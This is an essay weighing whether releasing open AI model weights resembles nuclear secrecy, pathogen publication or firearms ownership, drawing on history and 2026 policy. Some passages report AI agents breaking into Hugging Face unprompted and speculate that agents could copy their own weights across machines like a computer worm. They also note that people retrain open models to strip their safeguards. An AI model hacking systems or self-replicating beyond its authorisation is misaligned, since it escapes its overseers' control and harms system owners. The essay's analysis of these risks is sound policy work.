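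The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret information called restricted data. In its present form, the category includes all data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, on the production of fissile material, and on the use of that material to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen, unless officials have released it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The act also stopped the United States from sharing this information with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs.

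Secrecy had already failed against the country American officials worried about most. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, and other spies confirmed parts of it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 without American help. A group of scientists led by James Franck had warned the American government in June 1945 that the bomb could not stay secret "for more than a few years".

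The Soviet Union had much of the bomb's design by the summer of 1945 but needed four more years to test one. It had to find uranium and build reactors and factories, which largely determined how long the project took. Historians estimate that spying saved it about one to three years. A stolen copy of a model's weights, by contrast, is complete, and the thief can run it as soon as large enough computers are available. Espionage is therefore a greater threat to unpublished weights than it was to the bomb.

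In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to study how well secrecy worked against a country without spies. It hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons, and asked them to design a bomb using only public information. They could propose tests, and experienced staff would tell them what the results would have been. In 1967 they finished a design that the laboratory judged would probably have worked.

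The experiment is good evidence that secrecy cannot keep a basic design from a small team of capable scientists, but it is no evidence that such a team could have built a bomb. The physicists worked on paper for years, had help from experts who could simulate their tests, and could assume that their imaginary country already had the fissile material.

The law was tested in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced it together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, one of the very few times an American court has stopped a news story in advance on grounds of national security. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but feared that the article might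 help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He thought that if he was wrong to allow publication, the harm could be impossible to undo.

In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, with much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article, but this is weak evidence, since a government that had learned something useful from it would be unlikely to say so.

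The injunction bound one magazine but not other people who could work out the same facts. An American rule against publishing weights would likewise leave a laboratory in Beijing free to publish a similar model. But Hansen needed only a stamp to send his letter, whereas few organisations can train a leading model. A restriction on publication is therefore more likely to delay the spread of AI than it was to delay the spread of bomb designs. The lag between hosted and open models gives some idea of how long that delay might be. In July 2026, open models trailed hosted ones in hacking by four to seven months, much less than the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests.

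### How control of material fared

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations the first plan for controlling nuclear material. An international authority would take over every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mining onwards. The United States would destroy its own bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December, and the plan was never adopted.

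Hatz lists several explanations for the failure, including growing Cold War hostility, reluctance to give up sovereignty, too much secrecy, and domestic political manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is among those reviewed, stress that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that does the same. The warning applies to any treaty that would let two or three American companies keep their most capable models while everyone else promised not to publish one.

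The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, required less. The five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material, in exchange for help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues think this bargain became possible only because the superpowers could by then destroy each other, which gave them a common interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small.

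In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea withdrew from it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. International controls have also failed in other ways. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Inspectors visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s without noticing a secret weapons programme.

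It is hard to say how much the treaty and the inspections contributed to the good result. Many countries that could have built a bomb had an American promise of protection, or decided that a bomb was too expensive or too likely to provoke their neighbours. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) says that the system for controlling nuclear technology likely deserves some credit, and notes that nuclear terrorism has never occurred. Controls on material have plainly lasted longer than secrecy did. Fuchs gave the Soviets the bomb's design before the first bomb fell on Japan, but the material is still difficult to get eighty years later.

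### Scarcity or secrecy?

Karl Muth, a lecturer at the University of Chicago, concludes from this record in *Open-Source Nukes* that governments should publish safe, tested designs for basic nuclear weapons, because the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material protect the world far more than secret knowledge does. He describes this as a minority view. He notes that the microwave oven was invented three years after the first nuclear reactor, and that a policy of keeping its design secret forever would look absurd.

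Muth argues for publishing bomb designs on safety grounds. He says a state determined to build a bomb will experiment in secret, perhaps close to where people live, and may end up with a weapon that can go off by accident. He compares a public archive of designs to Volvo's decision in 1959 to let every carmaker use its three-point seatbelt, which spared other companies from developing worse ones. He adds that current law is so broad that a professor who draws a crude bomb diagram for undergraduates might be breaking it.

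Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, because of secrecy, a 1 in 5 chance of finding a workable design. If the two are independent, its chance of having both is 1 in 50,000. Publishing the design raises this to 1 in 10,000. The risk stays small because the material is scarce, as Muth says, but it is five times as large as before. That is a large increase when the harm is the destruction of a city, and Muth would have to show that safer weapons programmes are worth it.

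Muth also separates knowledge from material too sharply. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, took home plans for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. They helped Pakistan build its bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The case doesn't refute Muth, because he proposes publishing weapon designs, not plans for enrichment plants. But it shows that the material is scarce partly because the methods for making it are kept secret.

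For open models, Muth's distinction is more useful than his proposal. Someone using a model that explained bomb design perfectly would still need plutonium, so publishing the model would add limited risk. Hacking requires no rare material, so that limit doesn't apply. The argument that weights are harmless because "information alone never built a bomb" therefore works for nuclear weapons but not for hacking.

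Sastry and colleagues cite research on past weapons programmes which found that access to design information was often not enough. One reason is that much of the necessary skill is held by experienced people and is hard to write down. But a model, unlike a classified report, can answer questions, explain a step in another way, look at what went wrong and suggest what to try next, and an AI agent can do some of the work itself. Nobody has established how much practical skill models can pass on to a beginner. Until someone does, the record of bomb designs is a reason to doubt that published weights would be enough for a catastrophe, but it is not good evidence that they wouldn't be.

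### Chips and uranium

Even if governments cannot control model weights once they are public, they may be able to control what produces the weights. Sastry and colleagues compare uranium to the advanced chips on which companies train models. Mills turn mined ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into uranium suitable for a reactor or a bomb. Chip factories turn raw materials into chips, which data centres use to train models, some of them capable enough to be dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders can monitor them.

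As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it does the processing and isn't used up. The analogy still holds because the policy depends on there being few suppliers. For each type of equipment that the main group of nuclear exporting countries controls, there are between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips have only one. Governments could give chips serial numbers, record who buys them and inspect the data centres where they end up. But chips are not radioactive, so customs officers would find them harder to detect than uranium.

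Publishing the weights undermines this system. A trained model corresponds to enriched uranium, as in Hinton's argument, but unlike uranium it can be posted on a website. A person with moderate skill can then download and run it without the scarce chips needed for training, because running a model takes far less computing power. Sastry and colleagues therefore say that releasing weights has no obvious parallel in nuclear history. They still want rules in place before dangerous weights become widely available, because controls on chips would achieve much less afterwards.

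Other researchers doubt that chips can be controlled the way uranium is, even before a model is released. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that the system for controlling nuclear material is in effect an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, Chinese companies are learning to make their own, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. The article adds that a country's first nuclear weapon, however crude, changes its position at once, while the value of AI grows gradually as it improves.

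Events since then give each side some support. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet Chinese companies have still published models only months behind the best American ones. The controls did not stop those abilities from spreading, but the gap might have been smaller without them. Sastry and colleagues expect such controls to weaken as hardware and software improve, and propose using the time gained to prepare defences. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

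The best-developed nuclear analogy in AI policy is about chips. It suggests that governments could act earlier, when they can still see a large data centre and ask its owner what tests a model will have to pass before release. It also gives a reason to be careful about publishing model weights, because people can use a published model to avoid the chip controls. That reason is only as good as the controls themselves, and it is weak for models that developers can already train without restricted chips.

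### Is the analogy useful anyway?

Hatz reviewed 43 works, which she identified by searching academic databases, the web and reference lists. They cover the early history of the technology, strategy between states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. She found that many of them compare AI with nuclear technology in ways that don't require the two to be closely alike, which is the best defence of making the comparison.

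Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower held back from attacking during the Cold War because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea in 2025 to what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states are deterred from racing to build a dominant AI because rivals could sabotage the attempt. The differences between data centres and missiles are not enough to refute the proposal. The researchers drew precise questions from the older theory, such as whether each side could detect the other's project in time.

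Hatz argues that differences can be instructive too. They can show that a successful policy would not transfer. Many of the works reject an "IAEA for AI" that would copy the nuclear agency, because software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do most of the development, and governments don't agree about the danger the way they did after Hiroshima.

Hatz's review is a convincing account of how researchers use the analogy, but the way she chose the works makes it limited evidence that the analogy leads to good policy. She included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, and left out those that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Almost all the researchers in her sample had therefore already decided that drawing such lessons was worthwhile. The review also reports the works' recommendations without testing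 whether they are better than those of people who studied aviation or medicines instead.

Little of this defence applies to the decision on open weights. Deterrence theory concerns a few states that can identify and threaten each other, while anyone can download a published model and use it anonymously. Sastry and colleagues address publication most directly in the literature, observing that nuclear history has no clear counterpart to it. That negative lesson is useful, but a person could also reach it without the analogy, by thinking about how files work.

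Hatz also values nuclear history for making bold proposals respectable, but such proposals need not favour restraint. Hinton mentions nuclear weapons to argue that companies should stop publishing large models, but Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI first, and that the following year the American energy secretary called the race for AI "Manhattan Project 2".

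## Is releasing weights like releasing a pathogen?

People who worry about open models often compare releasing weights to releasing a virus, which multiplies and can't be recalled once it is spreading. They see this as a closer comparison than nuclear weapons, which fails once a model's weights are public, partly because uranium doesn't multiply. Biology also enters the debate because a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and speakers often shift between the two points.

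### A literal risk and an analogy

The claim that a model may help someone make a biological weapon is a literal claim about what the model can do, and its truth doesn't depend on whether models resemble viruses. Saying that releasing a model is like releasing a pathogen draws an analogy about the release, which could hold even for a model with no knowledge of biology.

Either claim can be true without the other. A hosted model that coached a terrorist through laboratory work would be a literal danger, even though its developer had not released the weights. A model trained without any biology would be useless to that terrorist, but if it were good at hacking, publishing its weights would create a risk that nobody could undo.

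Bengio made both the analogy and a literal claim about pathogens in one passage of his July 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He asked whether it would be best to share the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. Readers who found the answer obvious, he wrote, should think twice about sharing the algorithms and parameters (weights) of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches human ability across the board. A few sentences later, he warned that a hostile AI might choose biological weapons, because an attacker can prepare them in silence while defenders need time to find a cure. This warning is about actual pathogens, so evidence for it does not show that releasing weights is like releasing a pathogen.

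The two claims also call for different remedies. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives and scientists asked lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). They feared that AI would make biological weapons easier to get for would-be attackers, most of whom have been held back by a lack of knowledge. In November the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told the institutions it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* gives the deadline as July 2027. Screening reduces the literal risk from every model, open or hosted, but it doesn't stop a model from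 helping people break into hospitals' computers.

The size of the literal risk is uncertain because tests of models can't show how many people would try such an attack or succeed. Astral Codex Ten finds some reassurance in the record of past attempts. The median number of deaths on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, and the list leaves out people the police caught before they could attack. But the median is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. If 99 attacks kill nobody and one kills a million people, the median is zero and the average is 10,000. The attackers on the list also failed largely because they lacked skill, and a capable model might make up for that.

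### Live virus, genome or paper?

"Releasing a pathogen" can mean letting a live organism out of a laboratory, publishing its genome, or publishing a paper on how to alter it. Bengio's comparison of weights to a genome is better than a comparison to a live virus, because weights are also information. They do nothing until someone runs them, just as a genome on a website infects nobody.

Released weights and a published genome differ in how much work comes next. Someone with a genome still has to make the organism, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) argue in *Restricted Science* that written instructions are rarely enough for this kind of work. They interviewed scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute, which in 2010 announced a bacterial cell with a synthetic genome. The published paper described the team's trouble with one step in two sentences, but that step had failed for two years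 and the scientist in charge of it had wanted to give up. Later a colleague sat beside her and copied what she did with the same materials, but he got 20 successful results while she got about 2,000.

Weights have no such gap between the instructions and the product, because the file is the finished model. A beginner with a rented computer can run the same model that its developer has. Publishing weights is like publishing a genome in a world where anyone could rent a machine that turned genomes into organisms. The comparison with a research paper is weaker still, because readers of a paper have to repeat the work themselves, while anyone who downloads the weights already has the result of training.

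The answer to Bengio's question is also less obvious than he suggests. A public American database holds the genomes of the smallpox virus and the 1918 influenza virus. Scientists in China published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020. Vaccine makers started work within days, and the first vaccines to finish their trials were in use by December. Because that virus was already spreading, publishing its genome helped defenders a great deal and attackers little. The 1918 virus was extinct, so publishing its genome could add a danger that no longer existed in nature. The marginal risk differed, even though both genomes were those of deadly viruses.

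By the same reasoning, an open model that is no better than those already public resembles the Covid genome, and the first one to reach a dangerous ability resembles the 1918 genome. Bengio's position is consistent with this. He thought open models might be doing more good than harm to safety at the time, because academics can study them, and he was warning about much more capable ones. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said his research group uses leading open models.

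### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

| Feature | Releasing a live pathogen | Publishing its genome | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Occasionally, if people act early | Nobody can recall it | Nobody can recall them |
| Cost of copying | It copies itself | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, but someone has to do it |
| Scarce inputs | None once it is spreading | Laboratory, materials and skill | Computing power; for biological harm, a laboratory too |
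| Available substitutes | Natural pathogens | Other published genomes | Hosted models and other open models |
| Offence–defence balance | Vaccines take months or years | Helps both sides | Disputed, and different for each threat |
| Breadth of legitimate use | None for the release itself | Vaccine and outbreak research | Very wide |
| Visibility | People fall ill, but the origin may stay unclear | Hard to see who uses it | Hard to see |

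The comparison with pathogens works well for irreversibility, since both pathogens and weights can be hard to eliminate after release. In 1977 an influenza strain that had vanished twenty years earlier began to infect people again. It was so similar to samples from the 1950s that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and its descendants circulated until 2009. Weights may be even harder to eliminate. Health authorities ended the SARS outbreak of 2003 within months by isolating patients, after about 8,000 people had caught the disease. No similar measure would have removed Meta's first LLaMA model from the hard disks of the people who copied it.

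Countermeasures are also slow in both cases. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered, and a software fix helps only those who install it.

The comparison is weakest on how the two spread. People pass on a virus without wanting to, and usually before they know they have it, whereas each person who downloads a model chooses to. This difference matters for policy because quarantine works by breaking chains of infection. If each infected person infects two others, the twentieth round of infections reaches about a million people, but a measure that prevents more than half of those infections in every round makes the outbreak shrink. Closing half of the websites that offer a model would hardly reduce the number of people who have it, since people would download it from the other half.

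A virus also mutates as it spreads, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until someone retrains it. Many people deliberately make variants by retraining open models, and some do so to remove the safeguards.

### Would autonomous agents spread like a virus?

Software can spread without anyone's consent. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next and reached some 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, might in principle copy its own weights between computers in the same way. Agents running OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and breaking into computers is one of the things an agent would need to do to spread this way.

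An agent built on an open model can copy the weights to another machine, whereas one that depends on a hosted model stops working when the provider cuts it off, unless it can steal the weights. The agent would still need a computer that can run the model. A model as large as GLM-5.2 doesn't fit on an ordinary office computer, and the owner of a big enough machine is likely to notice unauthorized use. Models small enough for a laptop are much worse at hacking. This obstacle will shrink as small models improve, and an agent with money could rent computers instead of breaking into them.

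If agents of this kind do appear, the comparison with a pathogen will fit them well, and so will the remedies. Isolating infected machines and closing the flaw that lets the agent in would again protect everyone further down the chain of infection. But this prediction covers only some agents, and doesn't describe what happens when a programmer downloads a model to summarise documents.

### Few users or many?

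Only a few specialised laboratories have a lawful reason to keep live 1918 flu virus, so locking it up barely affects anyone else. Banks, schools, hospitals and hobbyists all use open models, so a similar restriction on a model could harm many more legitimate users, even if the model and the virus were equally dangerous.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it is more productive to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology than with electricity or the printing press, because the milder comparisons fail to convey the danger to national security. But this leaves out AI's benefits, even though the paper has just said that AI "spans virtually every sector". Electricity is the better comparison for the benefits and biology for the worst case, and a decision about release has to weigh both. The paper's more specific biological analogy works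 better. It compares the safeguards on AI systems with the screening of DNA orders, in which a supplier can refuse a suspicious customer. That comparison suits hosted models, but not private copies, which people can run without going through a supplier.

Attackers have a reason to hold back with pathogens that they lack with software. Bengio thinks armies have seldom used biological weapons mainly because a disease can spread back to the side that released it. A gang that uses an open model to break into a bank doesn't face that risk.

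### The 1918 genome

In October 2005, American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and the government published the virus's full genome in GenBank, a free online database. The journal *Science* had required this as a condition of publishing the research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government had created a year earlier to advise on research that could be misused, quickly supported publication. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye note that there was little public debate.

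The technologists Kurzweil and Joy (2005) objected in *A recipe for destruction*, a *New York Times* article that called the decision to publish the genome "extremely foolish" and the genome the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They wrote that no responsible scientist would publish exact plans for an atomic bomb, and that publishing the genome was worse because using it required no rare material such as plutonium and a virus could kill many more people than one bomb. They proposed publishing the scientific insights without the complete sequence, and perhaps giving the sequence to scientists who provided security assurances. They admitted that asking for the genome's withdrawal was like trying to get horses back into the barn. They also wanted a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defences against new viruses.

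Their point about plutonium is sound, and it exposes a weakness in treating all dangerous information alike. But they considered only whether attackers could get the material and gave too little weight to their lack of skill, which the Venter Institute's experience suggests is a serious barrier. No known attack has used the genome since 2005. This is mildly reassuring at best, because few groups have tried to make such weapons, and a model that could teach laboratory skills would weaken that barrier.

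American policy has since moved towards Kurzweil and Joy's position. Rules issued in 2024 put research on extinct pathogens under the closest scrutiny (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), and in July 2026 the government banned federal funding for recreating them. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) gives the 1918 virus as an example of what the ban covers. The government would no longer fund the 2005 recreation of that virus, which it celebrated at the time, but it can't withdraw the published genome.

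### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals through the air. H5N1 rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in Wisconsin. Fouchier told a conference that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. When the teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the editors asked the advisory board for its opinion.

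In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It judged that the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring birds did not justify the risk of misuse, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that people with a legitimate need were still supposed to get the details.

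Nobody had a way of doing that. Someone would have had to decide which influenza researchers qualified, send them the details and stop them from passing the details on. Partly for this reason, a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and twelve to six to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to publish. Both papers came out in full by the summer.

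The researchers themselves imposed the longer delay. About 40 of them agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of work, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes a year-long moratorium. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that it ended in January 2013 and that the American government issued new rules for such research the following month.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye think the board was wrong to ask for cuts, and they have a good point about procedure. The board interviewed the lead scientists and outside influenza experts, but not the people who had done the laboratory work, so it learned how hard the experiments were only after giving its advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye's wider conclusion, that fears of copying were exaggerated, is less well supported. Their examples show that outsiders struggle to repeat difficult work from a written account,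 but not that another expert laboratory would struggle too, and two teams had just reached similar results separately.

The board's task was close to impossible because it met so late. The viruses already existed, dozens of people knew about them, and newspapers were writing about a man-made plague. A company puts its reviewers in much the same position if it tests a model only after training it, announcing it and promising a download date.

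### From review to prohibition

American officials then tried to act earlier, when scientists applied for funding. In October 2014, after a series of accidents that included the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials on the NIH campus, the government paused funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Funding resumed in 2017, with a health department panel weighing the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals.

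Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. The agencies that paid for research also decided which proposals to refer. Britschgi also writes that NIH kept funding work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan during the pause, though NIH officials have denied that this work met the definition. Britschgi writes for a libertarian magazine and relies heavily on critics of the research, but the panel's dependence on funders for referrals is an obvious weakness whatever happened in Wuhan.

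In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until they had a new policy. NIH suspended 40 projects that July. Even people who wanted strict rules criticised the list, because it contained almost no work on viruses. According to Huxiu, about half the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of risky virus research, accused NIH staff of protecting virologists by failing to report their projects. The White House missed its September deadline for the new policy by more than ten months.

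The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent body reviews borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Scientists still assess their own projects first, but the body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

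The policy replaces rules from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and uses a general judgement of risk instead of a list of pathogens. A general standard can cover new dangers that a list would miss, but it makes it harder for scientists to tell whether their work is covered. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the result could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would hamper responses to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In November, Harvard Medical School still listed the suspended research as paused.

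### What did the reviews achieve?

Review before publication delayed the bird flu papers by some months and kept nothing secret. It did lead scientists to explain their work better, and it persuaded officials that they should ask questions before an experiment begins. Nobody can count the accidents that the later controls prevented, but the harm they did to research is a little easier to see. They stopped certain influenza experiments for a year and tuberculosis projects for more than a year, although hardly anyone thought the tuberculosis projects were dangerous.

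Some wrong refusals are unavoidable when danger is rare. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, and that a review stops 80% of those and 4% of the harmless ones. It will block 4 dangerous projects and about 40 harmless ones. The review may still be worthwhile if one of the four could have started a pandemic. Few companies can train a leading AI model, so reviewers of these models would have far fewer cases and could spend longer on each. But a wrong refusal would do more harm, because it would keep a tool from millions of people instead of stopping work in one laboratory.

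The pathogen rules work mainly through grants. Losing federal money for five years would seriously harm a university, but Moonshot and Z.ai receive no money from NIH, and neither do most companies that train large models. According to the 2026 policy, stopping privately funded virus research would take new legislation. A government that wanted to copy the system for AI would first have to pass a law.

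The policy also offers little support for treating weights as pathogens. It does not ban purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless foreign entities of concern are involved. The ban applies once someone plans to make the agent. Officials had considered the question, since the advisory board was already discussing risky software in 2022, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022). The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, so the exemption may not last. For now, the strictest American policy on pathogens distinguishes information from organisms, and weights count as information.

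### Biosafety levels and controlled access

Laboratories follow one of four biosafety levels, with stricter duties for more dangerous organisms. At level 1, students can work with harmless microbes on an open bench. At level 4, which is for agents such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits or work through sealed cabinets. Under current rules, laboratories with NIH funding must immediately report a clear exposure to a genetically modified agent at level 2, and even a possible exposure at levels 3 and 4. In August, NIH (2026) proposed extending its rules to natural pathogens and requiring laboratories to report any incident at levels 3 and 4.

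In 2023 Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels, which it described as loosely modelled on biosafety levels. It first applied the third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. This meant tighter security for the weights and stronger filters.

Biosafety levels are containment rules, so they suit hosted models and unpublished weights. For open models, they can serve only as a test of which ones may be released. Anyone can buy baker's yeast, but nobody thinks the public should be able to buy Ebola. A graded scheme could likewise allow the release of most models and hold back a few, which is close to what Amodei asked for in July 2026.

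A model's danger is harder to grade than a microbe's. Doctors have records of how often a disease kills, but testers have to guess what a model could do for people more inventive than they are. A model's grade can also go out of date after release, when users retrain it or connect it to better tools. A cautious scheme would therefore grade the most dangerous version testers can produce, as OpenAI tried to do before releasing gpt-oss.

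Controlled access is the middle course that Kurzweil and Joy wanted in 2005 and that the advisory board could not arrange in 2011. Some biological data is routinely shared this way. NIH lets approved researchers use people's genetic records under security rules, which it proposed to tighten in December 2025, though the rules are meant to protect privacy rather than to prevent attacks. Bengio suggests a similar arrangement for powerful AI, but would also make it technically impossible for trusted researchers to take the code away.

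Meta meant LLaMA's weights only for approved researchers, but they leaked, which shows why he needs that condition. Researchers could do much of the safety work that now depends on open weights by studying a model on its developer's machines, provided the developer let them look inside the model and retrain it. This arrangement wouldn't help a hospital that wants to keep its patients' records in its own building, or a country that doesn't want to depend on an American company.

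## Are model weights like firearms?

Roughly a third of American adults own a gun, while very few people have a lawful use for a dangerous virus. Gun law therefore has to deal with millions of private people who want to keep a dangerous thing for ordinary reasons, a problem that pathogen rules mostly avoid. People on both sides of the open-weights debate find support in the comparison with guns. Those who favour open models say that honest people need AI to defend themselves against criminals who will have it anyway. Those who favour limits can point out that the United States requires licensed dealers to check their buyers, even though the country has more guns than people.

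### The armed defender

Dean made an early version of the argument for open models in the September 2023 article *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*. Dean reasoned that nuclear weapons are safest with a few rational governments, because both sides lose a nuclear war. But Dean thought that guns make a society safer when many people have them, because the best answer to a mass shooter is another person with a gun. Dean thought AI was more like guns, because one AI system can offset another, much as a defence lawyer offsets a prosecutor, and therefore wanted the public to have open models such as Meta's Llama 2.

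Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, a gun-rights newsletter, argues that people who want AI to be free should rely on the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, more than on the First, which protects speech. On this reading, the Second Amendment leaves a technology in private hands even though it is dangerous. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restrictions could leave the most powerful AI to groups rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it.

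Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* in the summer of 2026. He wrote that a person with the only superhuman AI hacker could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had one, people would use it to secure their systems. He added that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models, just as police and armies have more weapons than criminals do.

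That addition changes the argument, because if safety depends on defenders having better models than everyone else, someone has to keep those models from the public for a while. Zuckerberg proposed that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can find and repair flaws early. This resembles Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. Defenders' combined computing power also does little for a rural clinic if nobody uses any of it on the clinic's behalf.

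Zuckerberg, like Dean, used the example of lawyers, and imagined a court made fairer because everyone had a superhuman lawyer. But in court the two sides meet at an agreed time, before a judge who makes both follow the rules, whereas a hacker chooses whom to attack and when.

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute used the gun comparison to argue against Zuckerberg. In *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, Wroe (2026) asked readers to imagine giving all 8.3 billion people very big guns in the hope that the good people would outshoot the bad. He noted that strategists had built careers on keeping the peace between just two nuclear superpowers. He also rejected the choice between unrestricted access and control by a few companies, arguing that elected governments can regulate AI without monopolising it.

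Knighton (2026), a gun-rights columnist, then accepted the comparison and drew the opposite conclusion in *Anti-Gun Argument Used to Discourage Widespread AI Really Means Put AI Everywhere*. He objected that statistics on gun deaths mix suicides, murders, accidents and justified shootings, and leave out the crimes that armed people prevent. He put defensive gun uses at between 500,000 and a couple of million a year. By this point the argument was about guns and added nothing new about AI.

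Unlike guns, AI agents can also choose their own targets. Platformer criticised Zuckerberg for treating AI safety as a question of who holds power, when people may also lose control of the systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on models that OpenAI controlled, and no criminal had told them to do it.

### Will only outlaws have AI?

The slogan "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns" combines a prediction that criminals will get a banned thing anyway with a claim that honest people will lose a means of defence.

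The slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns" is plausible in a country that already has some 400 million guns, since a thief can take one from a parked car. But criminals cannot train a model like GLM-5.3, so they can have only the models that a developer has published or failed to guard. If every capable laboratory kept its weights private and secure, most criminals would have nothing to download. Several Chinese laboratories publish theirs, so an American ban on publication would hardly keep criminals from models of that quality. It could still delay their access to a model much more capable than any public one, so the slogan is wrong about the first model to reach a new level of danger.

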